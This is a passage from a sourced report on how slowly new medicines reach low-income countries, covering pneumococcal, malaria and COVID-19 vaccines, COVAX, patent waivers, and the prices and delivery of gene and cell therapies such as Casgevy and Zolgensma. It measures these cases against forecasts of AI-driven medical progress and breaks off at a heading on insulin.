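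The criticism of the price has looked stronger since 2020, when the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply a third vaccine for $2 a dose. But donors had helped the institute, and its vaccine arrived ten years after GSK and Pfizer signed their contracts, so its price does not prove that any manufacturer would have accepted $2 in 2010. Waiting for the cheaper vaccine would have left tens of millions of children unprotected. A lower price cap, or more money held back for later competitors, might have avoided some of the cost.

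Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries reached roughly 50% around 2019. That was 19 years after the first licence but only about ten years after the broader vaccines became available. The ten-year interval comes close to the standard implied by Amodei's forecast, but this vaccine had a large fund, an experienced buyer and an existing system of infant vaccination.

### Malaria vaccines

Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, about 95% of them in Africa and most young children. The first malaria vaccine had no rich buyers to pay for the research, and it took far longer to develop than the pneumococcal vaccines.

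GSK and US Army researchers began work on the malaria vaccine RTS,S in the 1980s. European regulators gave it a favourable opinion in 2015, but the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted more evidence on its safety and on whether ordinary clinics could deliver four doses. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began pilots in 2019. The vaccine cut deaths from all causes among eligible children by 13%, and the WHO recommended it in October 2021. Other countries began routine use in January 2024, more than eight years after the European decision.

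The pilots compared areas with the vaccine to areas without it, so children in the comparison areas had to wait. GiveWell (2023) describes a $5 million grant to bring the vaccine to them about a year sooner. The sum was small for such a gain, which suggests that part of the delay came from a lack of planning and money for the next step.

In December 2021 Gavi agreed to pay for a wider rollout of the first malaria vaccine, but production was still far too small (Jerving, 2021, *Gavi decides to fund the rollout of world's first malaria vaccine*). A second vaccine, R21, eased the shortage because the Serum Institute, which developed it with the University of Oxford, can make it in much larger quantities. The World Health Organization recommended R21 in October 2023, and Côte d'Ivoire began using it nine months later. Countries could introduce R21 faster than the first vaccine because Gavi's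 funding and their own rollout plans were already in place.

Both vaccines cut malaria cases by more than half in the first year after vaccination. Where malaria is highly seasonal, four doses timed to the rainy season cut cases by about 75%, according to allAfrica's *Gavi and Unicef Secure Lower Malaria Vaccine Price* (2026). But the protection fades. GiveWell estimated that RTS,S would reduce cases by an average of 31% a year over four years, after allowing for missed doses and differences between trials and ordinary use.

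By late 2026, 25 African countries were giving malaria vaccines to children, and UNICEF had delivered more than 74 million doses, enough for at most 18.5 million full courses. On average, 80% of eligible children in these programmes got a first dose and 70% got three, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Seeks Sh28bn Grant to Expand Malaria Vaccination in Africa* (2026). These percentages do not cover all African children at risk, because many countries started in only some districts. The fourth dose is harder to deliver because it comes in a child's second year, when families make fewer routine clinic visits.

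Some countries report much larger benefits than those seen in the pilots. Ghana says that malaria deaths among children under five fell by 86% between 2019 and 2024. But bed nets, preventive drugs and better treatment also reduce malaria deaths, so the 13% fall in all deaths in the pilots is better evidence of the vaccine's effect.

Gavi and UNICEF have negotiated a price of $2.99 a dose for R21, or about $12 for a full course. RTS,S costs roughly €9 a dose, and the price should fall to €5.50 by early 2027 as production moves from GSK to the Indian company Bharat Biotech. A $12 course is still about 70% of what governments in low-income countries spend on health per person in a year, so the rollout depends on donors.

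Gavi is about $3 billion short of the budget it wanted for 2026 to 2030. It has cut 115 jobs and will make fewer exceptions to the rule that countries pay part of the cost of malaria vaccines, according to Devex's *A $3B funding shortfall leaves Gavi's board trying to fill the gaps*. According to a forecast in an internal document, the shortfall could mean up to 2.5 million fewer lives saved across all its programmes. Gavi also lowered its malaria vaccination target from 85% to 70% of eligible children in areas with moderate or high transmission.

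Manufacturing is no longer the main constraint on malaria vaccination. Giving Compass reports that manufacturers had more than 100 million malaria vaccine doses ready, but that Gavi planned to buy only a fraction of them. It cites a CGD estimate that buying and distributing as many doses as companies can make would prevent 800,000 more child deaths by 2030. To do this, Gavi would have had to triple its $1.4 billion malaria vaccine budget, and clinics would have had to deliver the extra doses.

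GiveWell has offered Gavi up to $214 million to restore the 85% target, with money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Gavi's board is due to decide on the grant in December 2026.

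## COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines are the closest precedent for the very fast invention that Amodei expects from AI. Moderna, a US biotechnology company, settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. That December, health services gave the first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial. From then on, the main limit was getting doses to people. A year later, 69% of people in high-income countries had completed their first course, compared with fewer than 4% in low-income countries, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022).

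### Who got the first doses

Rich governments ordered vaccines in 2020, before anyone knew which would work. Developed countries with 13% of the world's population had secured 51% of doses in advance, according to *From Necessity to Flexibility*. The orders gave companies money and a reason to build factories early, which helped every country in the end, but they also made later buyers wait longer for doses.

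Gavi, the World Health Organization and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine research, set up COVAX in 2020 to share doses more fairly. The scheme pooled vaccine purchases and was open to rich and poor countries. Gavi describes a plan for 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Poorer countries would get 950 million free, enough for about 20% of their people, and countries that paid for their own doses would get up to 950 million. The rest would go to stateless people and others in humanitarian crises.

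An independent evaluation published by Gavi found that COVAX's designers had been too optimistic about how rich countries would behave. Donors pledged most of COVAX's funds for poorer countries in late December 2020 or early 2021, after rich countries had placed large orders, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX Shortcomings Under Microscope Ahead of Gavi Vaccine Alliance Board Meeting*. Gavi acknowledged that it could have reserved doses sooner with earlier funding.

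COVAX relied heavily on the vaccine that AstraZeneca developed with the University of Oxford. In June 2020, about six months before any regulator approved the vaccine, AstraZeneca licensed the Serum Institute of India to make it for low- and middle-income countries. COVAX's early deal with the institute helped expand supply. But in the spring of 2021 a huge wave of infections hit India, and the government halted vaccine exports for several months. AstraZeneca's deliveries were also late. By September it had delivered 64 million of the 170 million doses in a contract signed almost a year earlier, according to Airforce Technology (2021).

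That month COVAX cut its forecast for the year to 1.425 billion doses, as reported in Medical Xpress' *Covax eyes vaccines for just 20% of people in poor nations* (2021). It delivered just under a billion. Poorer countries got 833 million of their planned 950 million, so most of the missing doses had been meant for countries that could pay. But poorer countries got very few doses in the first half of the year, and deliveries rose significantly only in the last three months.

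Donations from rich countries filled part of the gap, but they came slowly. By 27 August 2021, donors had shipped about 10% of the nearly 900 million doses they had promised, according to Devex's *The EU promised 200M vaccine doses. How many has it delivered?*. Some countries got COVAX supplies months late or with little notice, which delayed second doses. Some doses were so close to their expiry date that governments returned them or threw them away, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world* (2021).

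### Coverage by income group

The table shows the share of people who had completed their first course of vaccination, usually two doses.

| Date | High income | Upper-middle income | Lower-middle income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2021 | 69% | 50% | 30% | 4% |
| Mid-2022 | Nearly 75% | | | 14% |
| July 2023 | 75% | 79% | 59% | 27% |

The first row comes from Watson and colleagues, who left out China, so the upper-middle-income figure is too low for the group as a whole. The mid-2022 figures are from the Irish Examiner's *Covid vaccine figures lay bare global inequality as global target missed*, and the 2023 figures are from *Causes and costs of global COVID-19 vaccine inequity*.

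Vaccination coverage in low-income countries was therefore between 14% and 27% at the end of 2022. In the World Health Organization's African region, which includes some richer countries, coverage rose from 6.3% at the end of 2021 to 26.4% a year later, according to *COVID-19 Vaccination in the WHO African Region*.

COVID-19 vaccines spread very quickly compared with earlier products. Lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, passed 50% coverage within about two and a half years of the first dose, a shorter lag than for any other product described so far. Low-income countries reached 27% in the same time, while HPV vaccine took 19 years to reach 29% of girls in the countries Gavi supports. But coverage in Africa then stalled, and was only 32.4% in August 2024, according to ONE Data's *COVID-19 Response*. Speed also mattered more than it does for most medicines, because doses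 that arrived after a wave of infections were too late to prevent the deaths it caused.

### Lives saved, and lives that more doses would have saved

Watson and colleagues used a model of 185 countries and territories to estimate how many people would have died without vaccines. The model divides each population by age and tracks how people become infected, recover and later lose their immunity. The researchers entered the vaccinations each country gave and adjusted the rate of transmission over time until the model reproduced the country's deaths. They ran it again with the same transmission trend but no vaccines. The difference between the two death tolls is the estimated number of deaths averted.

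"Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination" estimated that vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths (95% range 19.1 to 20.4 million) between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021, and that 31.4 million people would have died without them. These figures are based on excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number. Based only on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, the estimate was 14.4 million deaths averted (13.7 to 15.9 million).

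The researchers also modelled two targets for the end of 2021. COVAX aimed to fully vaccinate 20% of people in the poorer countries it supplied for free, and the World Health Organization aimed for 40% in every country.

| Income group | Deaths averted | Per 10,000 people | Further deaths averted at 20% | Further deaths averted at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8.0 million | 66 | | 20 |
| Upper-middle | 4.2 million | 37 | | 51,000 |
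| Lower-middle | 7.4 million | 22 | 76,000 | 348,000 |
| Low | 180,000 | 3 | 82,000 | 200,000 |
| World | 19.8 million | 31 | 157,000 | 599,000 |

Meeting the COVAX target would have prevented an estimated 148,000 to 165,000 more deaths worldwide, and meeting the World Health Organization's 40% target would have prevented 578,000 to 622,000 more. In low-income countries, meeting the 40% target would have more than doubled the number of lives saved.

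Even 599,000 deaths is only 3% of the number that vaccines averted worldwide. One reason is that low-income countries have young populations, and young people were less likely to die of COVID-19. Another is that the researchers modelled the targets by multiplying each country's actual vaccinations by a constant factor throughout the year. A country that got most of its doses in November still gets most of them in November in the model. The estimates therefore include the harm from having too few doses, but not the harm from getting them late.

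The ranges also understate the uncertainty. They reflect uncertainty about transmission and how well the vaccines worked, but many poor countries don't register most deaths, so their excess deaths are estimates too. In low-income countries, the estimate of deaths averted is about nine times higher when it is based on excess deaths instead of reported deaths. The researchers also assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Rich countries relaxed their restrictions because they had vaccines and would probably have kept more restrictions without them, so 19.8 million may be too high.

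Reaching the COVAX target would have required about 4% more fully vaccinated people across the modelled countries, or roughly 100 million people and 200 million doses. By then, about 340 million people, 4.3% of the world's population, had already had a booster.

### Late orders and scarce capacity

Factories could not make enough vaccine for everyone in 2021, and who got the scarce doses depended largely on who had ordered first and which governments controlled the factories. The shortage alone does not explain the gap between rich and poor countries. By 8 December 2021, 45.5% of the world's people had received two doses, so every country could have passed the 40% target if countries had shared those doses equally.

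Ordering earlier would have helped COVAX but would not have been enough. COVAX had an early deal with the Serum Institute and still lost most of its expected supply when India stopped exports. The halt probably saved lives in India, but countries that depended on Indian doses had to wait. Watson and colleagues found that the benefits of vaccination were at first concentrated in lower-middle-income countries because of the Indian wave. A scheme with factories in several countries would have been less exposed to one government's decision.

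### Patents and the trade waiver

In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend parts of TRIPS for COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. In June 2022, members agreed on a much narrower measure, the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022), which covers only vaccine patents. Governments could already grant compulsory licences, so the main change was to let manufacturers in developing countries export any share of their output to other developing countries.

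Governments that use the decision must report doing so, and none had reported using it by the end of 2025, according to the WTO's *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026). The decision expires in June 2027. Talks on extending it to tests and treatments failed in February 2024 (KEI, *WTO charts a course for addressing the role of IP*).

This is weak evidence that patents did not matter, because the decision came 18 months after the first dose, when vaccines were no longer scarce. Bolivia's experience is a better test because doses were still scarce in 2021, when it told the World Trade Organization that it wanted to import vaccines under the 2003 rules on exporting medicines made under compulsory licences. No government offered to license a manufacturer to supply it, according to South Centre's *Matrix of Key Issues in the WTO TRIPS Council* (2024). Countries have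 used those rules only once, when Canada supplied Rwanda. The legal route around patents was therefore hard to use when it was most needed, although it is unclear whether a new manufacturer could have made Bolivia's doses in time.

The drug industry's international federation argued that trade barriers were a bigger obstacle than patents (Balfour, 2022, *WTO waives intellectual property rights for COVID-19 vaccines*). The federation has an interest in defending patents, but India's export halt supports its point about trade.

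### Manufacturing know-how

A patent waiver could not have provided the knowledge needed to make the vaccines. A skilled chemist can often work out how to make an HIV pill from its published formula, as Indian companies did. A vaccine is harder to copy because small changes in how a factory makes it can affect whether it works. Companies keep many details of the process secret, and losing a patent does not oblige them to share those details. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing process with the South African company that later tried to reproduce its vaccine.

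AstraZeneca shared its process with the Serum Institute, which was making doses in large quantities by early 2021. The institute was already one of the world's largest vaccine manufacturers, so a less experienced company would have needed longer.

The mRNA technology transfer programme shows how slow it can be to transfer vaccine technology without the original company's help. Moderna's vaccine uses mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein of the virus, which the immune system then learns to recognise. In June 2021 the World Health Organization announced a training and development centre at Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, according to WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme*. The Medicines Patent Pool helps run the programme, which is meant to pass the technology on to about 15 manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries.

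Afrigen took the composition of Moderna's vaccine from public information and designed its own manufacturing process and 14 methods for testing the product. Its vaccine worked in animals, but the programme dropped plans to test it in people. According to the Medicines Patent Pool, Afrigen received accreditation for good manufacturing practice, the standard for producing medicines for people, only in May 2026, almost five years after the programme's launch.

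By October 2026 the programme had completed four demonstrations of the technology for its partner manufacturers and planned three more by the end of the year. It was behind schedule, since Medicines Patent Pool's *From vision to reality* had projected that all the partners would have demonstrated the technology by December 2026. Missing know-how only partly explains the delay. Demand for new COVID-19 vaccines had also collapsed, so there was less reason to hurry.

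The programme now aims to use the technology against other diseases, including tuberculosis, HIV and pandemic flu. Its target is production in at least 10 countries, with capacity for up to 1.9 billion doses in a pandemic, according to the Medicines Patent Pool (2025). It is seeking €25 million for coordination between 2027 and 2030, but will need separate funding to develop the products. Without vaccines to sell between pandemics, new factories could sit idle and lose their trained staff. The programme may also do little to lower prices. Researchers quoted in Health Policy Watch's *WHO's mRNA Vaccine Hub Faces Uncertainty and Shortfalls* say its conditions on affordability are weak.

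### Delivery and demand

Until early 2022, a shortage of doses was the biggest constraint on vaccination in Africa, and most African countries were relatively good at using the few doses they got, according to ONE Data. Hesitancy and weak clinics therefore cannot explain most of the gap in vaccination in 2021. Poor countries had also begun to vaccinate the people who most needed protection. In the poorest quarter of countries, the median country reporting data had vaccinated 59% of its health workers by December 2021, according to *Global disparities in the introduction, scale-up, and effectiveness evaluation of COVID-19 vaccines*.

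Delivery became more important as supplies grew. In June 2021 Gavi approved $775 million to help countries deliver the vaccines, but only a small part had reached them by the end of the year. Some countries were not ready when large shipments arrived, and others had little political commitment or demand. The campaigns also drew staff and money away from routine childhood vaccination, and childhood coverage fell.

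Liberia, though very poor, fully vaccinated 64% of its population during 2022 and ended the year above 70%. Algeria and Gabon are much richer, but each vaccinated 3% of its people or fewer that year. Vaccines were widely available by then, so differences this large probably came from how governments ran their campaigns and whether people still wanted the vaccine. Many Africans had already been infected, and young people had a low risk of dying, so people had less reason to get vaccinated than a year earlier.

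## Gene and cell therapies

Gene and cell therapies treat disease by changing a patient's genes or cells. Like COVID-19 vaccines, they are hard to copy, but they are often hard to give as well, while almost any clinic could give the vaccines. Casgevy, the first approved medicine made with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, can stop the attacks of severe pain that sickle cell disease causes. British regulators were the first to approve it, in November 2023. By September 2026, about 190 patients had probably received it outside trials. No country in sub-Saharan Africa, where most babies with sickle cell disease are born, had approved it by then.

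### How Casgevy works

Sickle cell disease comes from an inherited fault in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The fault makes the cells stiff and crescent-shaped, so they block small blood vessels and cause pain, strokes and organ damage. Before birth, the body uses fetal haemoglobin, a form the fault does not affect. A gene called BCL11A helps switch that form off after birth.

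Casgevy edits BCL11A so that the patient makes fetal haemoglobin again, as CRISPR Therapeutics (2026), which developed the treatment with the US company Vertex, explains. It also treats severe beta thalassaemia, in which patients make too little haemoglobin and need regular transfusions. For a patient with sickle cell disease, treatment has five steps:

1. For at least two months, the patient gets regular blood transfusions, which dilute the sickle-shaped cells.
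2. A drug moves blood-making stem cells out of the bone marrow and into the bloodstream, where a machine filters them out over two or three days. Many patients have to come back for another round because the first yields too few cells.
3. The hospital ships the cells to a central plant. Technicians use an electrical pulse to get the CRISPR enzyme into them, and the enzyme cuts the DNA at BCL11A. Editing, testing and freezing the cells can take six months.
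4. The patient goes into hospital for four days of busulfan, a chemotherapy drug that kills the stem cells left in the marrow and makes room for the edited ones.
5. Staff thaw the edited cells and infuse them into a vein. Until the cells settle in the marrow and start making blood, the patient has little defence against infection, so the hospital stay lasts four to six weeks.

In the main sickle cell trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. All of them had previously had two or more a year. The most dangerous step is the chemotherapy with busulfan, which can cause infertility. In a trial of younger children, one child with beta thalassaemia died of complications from the drug. Vertex is developing a gentler replacement, but in August 2026 it was still preparing for the first tests in people (Vertex, 2026).

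Zolgensma, from the Swiss company Novartis, is much easier to give. It treats spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles and, in its most severe form, usually kills children before age two. Zolgensma uses the shell of a harmless virus to carry a working copy of the missing gene into the child's cells. The child needs one infusion of about an hour, with no cell collection or chemotherapy, and one production batch can supply many children.

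Hospitals still have to test the child for antibodies to the virus, give steroids for two months or more and watch the liver closely. Two children died of liver failure after treatment in 2022. Babies do best when doctors treat them before symptoms appear, because dead nerve cells do not grow back. Treating them that early usually requires a newborn screening programme.

### Prices and patients

The table gives US list prices at launch for six of these therapies.

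| Therapy | Disease | First approval | US list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolgensma | Spinal muscular atrophy | 2019 | $2.1 million |
| Casgevy | Sickle cell disease, beta thalassaemia | 2023 | $2.2 million |
| Zynteglo | Beta thalassaemia | 2019 | $2.8 million |
| Lyfgenia | Sickle cell disease | 2023 | $3.1 million |
| Hemgenix | Haemophilia B | 2022 | $3.5 million |
| Lenmeldy | Metachromatic leukodystrophy, a fatal brain disease | 2020 | $4.25 million |

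Companies defend these prices by comparing them with the cost of the treatments they replace. When Zolgensma launched, its main rival cost $750,000 in the first year and $375,000 in every later year, or more than $4 million over ten years. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US group that assesses drug prices, judged in 2023 that a gene therapy for sickle cell disease would be worth $1.35 million to $2.05 million, slightly less than Casgevy costs. This reasoning works for an insurer that would otherwise pay for decades of hospital care, but not for a health ministry that now spends very little on each patient and so would save almost nothing.

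Casgevy was slow to reach patients even in rich countries. The first infusions outside trials were in the third quarter of 2024 (Fierce Pharma, *Vertex's Casgevy breaks ground with 1st commercial patient infusions*). By mid-October that year, 45 hospitals were ready to offer the treatment and had collected cells from about 40 patients (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2024). A year later, nearly 300 patients had been referred, about 165 had completed a first cell collection and 39 had received their edited cells (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2025). The number of infusions was then close to the number of patients with cells collected a year earlier, which suggests that patients typically wait about a year between collection and infusion.

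Vertex (2026) reports that another 30 patients received Casgevy in the last quarter of 2025, bringing the total to 69. Sales give a rough estimate of how many more have been treated since. Casgevy earned $116 million in 2025 from 64 patients, or about $1.8 million each. In the first nine months of 2026 it earned about $218 million, including $99 million in the third quarter, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026). At $1.8 million each, that would be about 120 more patients, for a total of about 190.

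Vertex counted more than 60,000 eligible patients aged 12 and over in the countries that had approved Casgevy by February 2026, so about 0.3% of them have been treated. Third-quarter sales were nearly six times those of a year earlier, so the number treated is growing fast. But at that quarter's pace of roughly 55 patients, treating half of those eligible would take more than 130 years. Many may also not want a treatment that involves chemotherapy.

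A lack of insurance does not explain most of the gap. According to Vertex, about 90% of US patients had insurance that covered Casgevy by the end of 2025. Regulators have not been slow either. *FDA Expands Indication for Vertex’s CASGEVY to Children* (Big Molecule Watch, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its approval of Casgevy to children as young as two in the summer of 2026. The decision came within 53 days of Vertex's application and made about 5,500 more patients eligible.

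Zolgensma had almost the same list price as Casgevy, but about three years after its approval it had reached more than 2,300 children, roughly 12 times as many patients. The method of delivery matters because Zolgensma's one-hour infusion is much easier to provide to many patients than Casgevy's year of appointments followed by a month in hospital. Other factors also contribute to the gap. Novartis's count includes children in trials and free-access schemes, and parents of a baby who may die within months have more reason to accept a new treatment quickly.

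Regulators have approved Casgevy in 39 countries, all of them high-income and in North America, Europe or the Middle East. But about 400,000 of the roughly 515,000 babies born with sickle cell disease in 2021 were born in sub-Saharan Africa. One course costs $2.2 million, which is as much as governments in low-income countries spend on health in a year for about 129,000 people.

Free Casgevy would not solve the problem either. If 400,000 African patients a year each spent five weeks in hospital, they would fill about 38,000 beds year-round. The beds would have to be in units that can protect patients with almost no immune defences. Only a few countries in sub-Saharan Africa have hospitals that perform bone marrow transplants, which need the same kind of unit.

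Many African children with sickle cell disease still do not get hydroxyurea, a daily pill used for decades that, like Casgevy, raises fetal haemoglobin. In a trial of about 600 children in Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya and Uganda, pain crises fell by about half and deaths fell from 3.6 to 1.1 per 100 children per year. The trial compared the children's health during treatment with their health in the two months before it, without a placebo group, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. But hydroxyurea is cheap and needs no transplant unit. Wider newborn testing and a steady supply of the drug would probably save many more African children over the next few years than Casgevy could.

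### Why generic companies cannot simply copy them

Generic competition cut the price of HIV pills by more than 95%, partly because a generic pill is easy to compare with the original. The generic company has to show that its pill contains the same chemical and releases it into the blood at nearly the same rate. A study in a few dozen healthy volunteers is usually enough, and the company does not have to repeat the trials that tested whether the original drug works.

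There is no such test for a gene therapy. A dose of Zolgensma contains about 110 trillion virus particles per kilogram of the child's weight. Some virus shells come out of production empty, and the share depends on how the factory grows and purifies them. Two products can carry the same gene and still differ in strength or safety. Regulators therefore treat the manufacturing process as part of the product, and a copy made by another process would probably need its own trials in patients. For a rare disease, a second company might struggle to find enough patients for those trials.

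Even the original manufacturer has to show that its product is still the same after it changes its manufacturing process. In 2019 the FDA found that the Novartis subsidiary that made Zolgensma had submitted manipulated data from mouse tests comparing an earlier version of the therapy with a later one. The agency kept Zolgensma on the market because it still found the evidence from patients convincing. But the case shows that such comparisons are hard even for a company with all the production records.

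Casgevy is even harder to copy, because every batch is made from one patient's cells and treats only that patient. Another company could not buy a box of it to compare with its own version. It would have to set up a plant, run trials and train hospitals to collect and return the cells. Producing on a larger scale also saves little, unlike with pills, because a plant that edits cells for a thousand patients still has to process and test a thousand separate batches.

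A compulsory licence would remove the patent barrier but would not give the new manufacturer the original company's production methods. Lack of access to these methods also held back copies of COVID-19 vaccines. A voluntary licence that included them could do more. Vertex is the only manufacturer of Casgevy and holds an exclusive licence to it, according to CRISPR Therapeutics.

### Paying only if it works

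Buyers of gene therapies take an unusual risk because they pay for a lifetime of benefit before anyone knows how long the effect lasts. Under an outcome-based contract, the buyer either pays in instalments that stop if the treatment fails, or pays upfront and gets a refund if it fails.

Brazil reached such an agreement with Novartis for Zolgensma in 2025. The health ministry pays 40% of the price when the child is treated and another 20% each after two, three and four years, provided the child has reached agreed goals for movement. It expected to treat 137 children in the first two years. A middle-income country can therefore buy a gene therapy for its public health system, at least for a disease with few patients.

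These contracts protect buyers from failure but do not make a successful treatment much cheaper. In Casgevy's trial, 2 of 31 patients did not go a full year without a severe crisis. If Vertex refunded the full price for the same share of patients, the average cost would fall by only about 6%, from $2.2 million to $2.06 million.

The largest experiment with outcome-based payment is the US government's Cell and Gene Therapy Access Model. More than half of Americans with sickle cell disease have Medicaid, which each state runs separately. Treating ten patients in one year could cost a state more than $20 million. The federal government therefore negotiated with the makers of Casgevy and Lyfgenia for all the states that wanted to take part. The companies give discounts, pay rebates if the therapies do not work as promised, and pay for storing eggs or sperm before chemotherapy.

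By July 2025, 33 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico had joined the scheme, covering about 84% of Medicaid patients with sickle cell disease. Casgevy sales have since grown several-fold, but this is weak evidence that the scheme works, because patients who had their cells collected in 2024 and early 2025 were due for treatment anyway, and sales also grew outside the United States. The discounts are confidential, so other governments cannot use them in their own price negotiations.

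### When companies leave

The US company bluebird bio withdrew Zynteglo from Europe even though it had offered to let insurers pay in instalments. It asked for €1.575 million over five years, with the later payments due only if the treatment kept working. German insurers offered at most about half of that. Bluebird left Germany in 2021 and then the rest of Europe, also withdrawing Skysona, a therapy for a fatal childhood brain disease that European regulators had approved in summer 2021. Both treatments had worked in trials. Bluebird kept selling them in the United States but continued to lose money, and in 2025 two investment firms bought it for a tiny fraction of its former value.

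Glybera, approved in 2012 for a rare disorder of fat digestion, was Europe's first approved gene therapy. It cost about $1 million, and only one patient received it outside trials before its maker, uniQure, let the approval lapse in 2017.

These withdrawals suggest that high prices do not always bring high profits. A company has to run a plant, keep hospitals trained and monitor patients for years, so with a few dozen patients a year it may lose money even at $2 million each. If companies cannot sell such therapies profitably in Germany, they have little reason to seek approval in Ghana.

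A charity can sometimes take over a therapy that a company gives up. In 2023, the Italian research charity Fondazione Telethon took over Strimvelis, a gene therapy for children born without a working immune system, after the company selling it gave it up. In December 2025, the charity won US approval for a second therapy of its own. Charities can keep a treatment for a very rare disease available this way, but donors would have to give far more to do the same for sickle cell disease.

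### A lottery and a cheaper Indian therapy

In 2020 Novartis began giving away up to 100 doses of Zolgensma a year in countries that had not approved it. Doctors applied for their patients, and an independent body picked children at random every two weeks. Patient groups objected that a lottery was a cruel way to choose between dying babies and ignored how urgently each child needed treatment. Novartis replied that supply was limited and that a random draw did not favour any country or family.

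About 300 children in some three dozen countries had received free doses by Novartis's last detailed count. The programme was very valuable to those families, but roughly 13,000 babies are born with spinal muscular atrophy each year, so 100 doses would treat fewer than 1% of them. A donation also doesn't enable anyone else to make the treatment, and the company can end it at any time.

India has had more success by developing its own product. CAR-T therapy treats some blood cancers by taking a patient's immune cells, adding a gene that makes them attack the cancer, and returning them. The first such therapy cost $475,000 when it won US approval in 2017. In 2023 India approved NexCAR19, which the company ImmunoACT developed with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and the Tata Memorial hospital. It costs about $30,000 to $50,000. In its trials, 73% of the 51 patients whose results could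 be assessed responded to the treatment. Western products have had similar results, but the NexCAR19 trials were small and did not compare it with them directly.

The virus that inserts the gene is one of the most expensive ingredients, and ImmunoACT saved money by making its own. It also saved by paying Indian salaries. Like Casgevy, NexCAR19 is made from each patient's own cells, so its price shows that a treatment made one patient at a time need not cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A public hospital in Barcelona has also produced a CAR-T therapy for about €90,000.

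But NexCAR19 was not a generic, so ImmunoACT had to design a therapy and test it in patients. It won approval in India with help from a major cancer centre and scientists who had worked on the technology for years. Few poorer countries could do the same. The price is still up to 18 times India's annual economic output per person, and patients need a hospital that can manage dangerous immune reactions.

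India is now trying to repeat this for sickle cell disease, which is common among its tribal communities. In November 2025 the government presented a CRISPR treatment called BIRSA 101, which a public laboratory developed and licensed to the Serum Institute. If it passes its trials, it could lower prices far more than a discount on Casgevy would. Patients would still need stem cell collection and chemotherapy.

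### Editing cells inside the body

The best hope of avoiding both is to edit cells inside the body. A company can pack the instructions for the editing enzyme into tiny fat droplets, much like those in mRNA vaccines, for infusion into a vein. Patients with the same target gene could get the same product, so one batch could treat many of them.

The droplets naturally collect in the liver, so gene editing in the liver is furthest ahead. CTX310, from CRISPR Therapeutics, disables a liver gene that slows the removal of fats from the blood. In ten patients with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of blood fat, a single infusion cut those levels by 63%, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics CTX310 cuts triglycerides 63% in Phase 1b data* (2026). The trial was too small to establish safety or show whether patients live longer. The FDA has given the treatment two designations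 meant to speed its development.

Safety problems could slow this work. In October 2025 regulators halted two trials of a liver-editing treatment from another US company, Intellia, after a patient developed severe liver damage. The patient later died. An edit is meant to be permanent, so doctors cannot stop the treatment as they would a pill. To use such treatments safely, poor countries would need laboratories that can monitor the liver and hospitals that can treat liver damage.

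The stem cells involved in sickle cell disease are in the bone marrow, which is harder to reach than the liver. In 2019 the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation each pledged at least $100 million to develop gene-based cures for sickle cell disease and HIV that would be practical in Africa. CRISPR Therapeutics is also working on droplets that reach blood stem cells. In August 2026 it had several treatments that edit liver cells in human trials, but its blood stem cell programme was at an earlier stage. Even if a trial began in 2027 and went well, approval would probably take several more years.

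Such a product would solve much of the delivery problem, but it might not be cheap. Zolgensma already works inside the body, needs only one infusion and is made in batches that each treat many patients, yet Novartis charges $2.1 million for it. That price reflects production costs, what insurers will pay and how few patients there are. Editing treatments for common conditions such as high cholesterol may be a better guide to future prices, because they will have to compete with cheap pills and could sell to millions of people. For sickle cell disease, a low price in Africa would probably still require a licence or a large buyer.

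Customised editing addresses a different problem, the thousands of mutations that are each too rare to attract a company. KJ Muldoon, born in Philadelphia in August 2024, had a mutation that prevented his liver from clearing ammonia, which can cause brain damage or death. In six months, a team led by Kiran Musunuru and Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas designed, tested and produced a treatment to correct that mutation. He received three doses between February and April 2025. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed half as much of his ammonia-lowering medicine, and he went home in June. His doctors do not call him cured. They do not know how many cells they corrected, because they avoided the risk of a liver biopsy.

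They have put the cost at close to that of a liver transplant, roughly $800,000, although suppliers donated some of the work. Later treatments could cost less because the fat droplets and the editing enzyme can be reused, and only the short guide sequence that directs the enzyme to the mutation has to change. Regulators could lower the cost further by accepting earlier safety data instead of requiring a full set of tests for each new guide. The FDA outlined such an approach in November 2025 and published draft guidance in February 2026. The approach would let a company win approval based on a few patients treated in succession, if the biology is well understood and the patients clearly improve.

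AI might help choose the guide RNA and predict unwanted edits. But KJ's treatment also depended on doctors who recognised his condition within days of his birth, a laboratory that sequenced his genes and a hospital that kept him alive for the six months it took to make the drug. Most babies born with his disease in poor countries would die before anyone identified the mutation.

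## Insulin and the GLP-1 drugs

Most of the diseases in Amodei's recent predictions are chronic, and the donors who paid for HIV drugs and vaccines pay for very little treatment of chronic disease. Non-communicable diseases cause about three-quarters of deaths worldwide but get only about 2% of health aid. Diabetes shows how a good medicine spreads with little donor money. Insulin is more than a century old, but most people who need it in low- and middle-income countries still don't get it. Semaglutide, a newer drug for diabetes and obesity, lost its legal protection in several large countries in 2026, and generic companies quickly entered the market.

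### Insulin after a century

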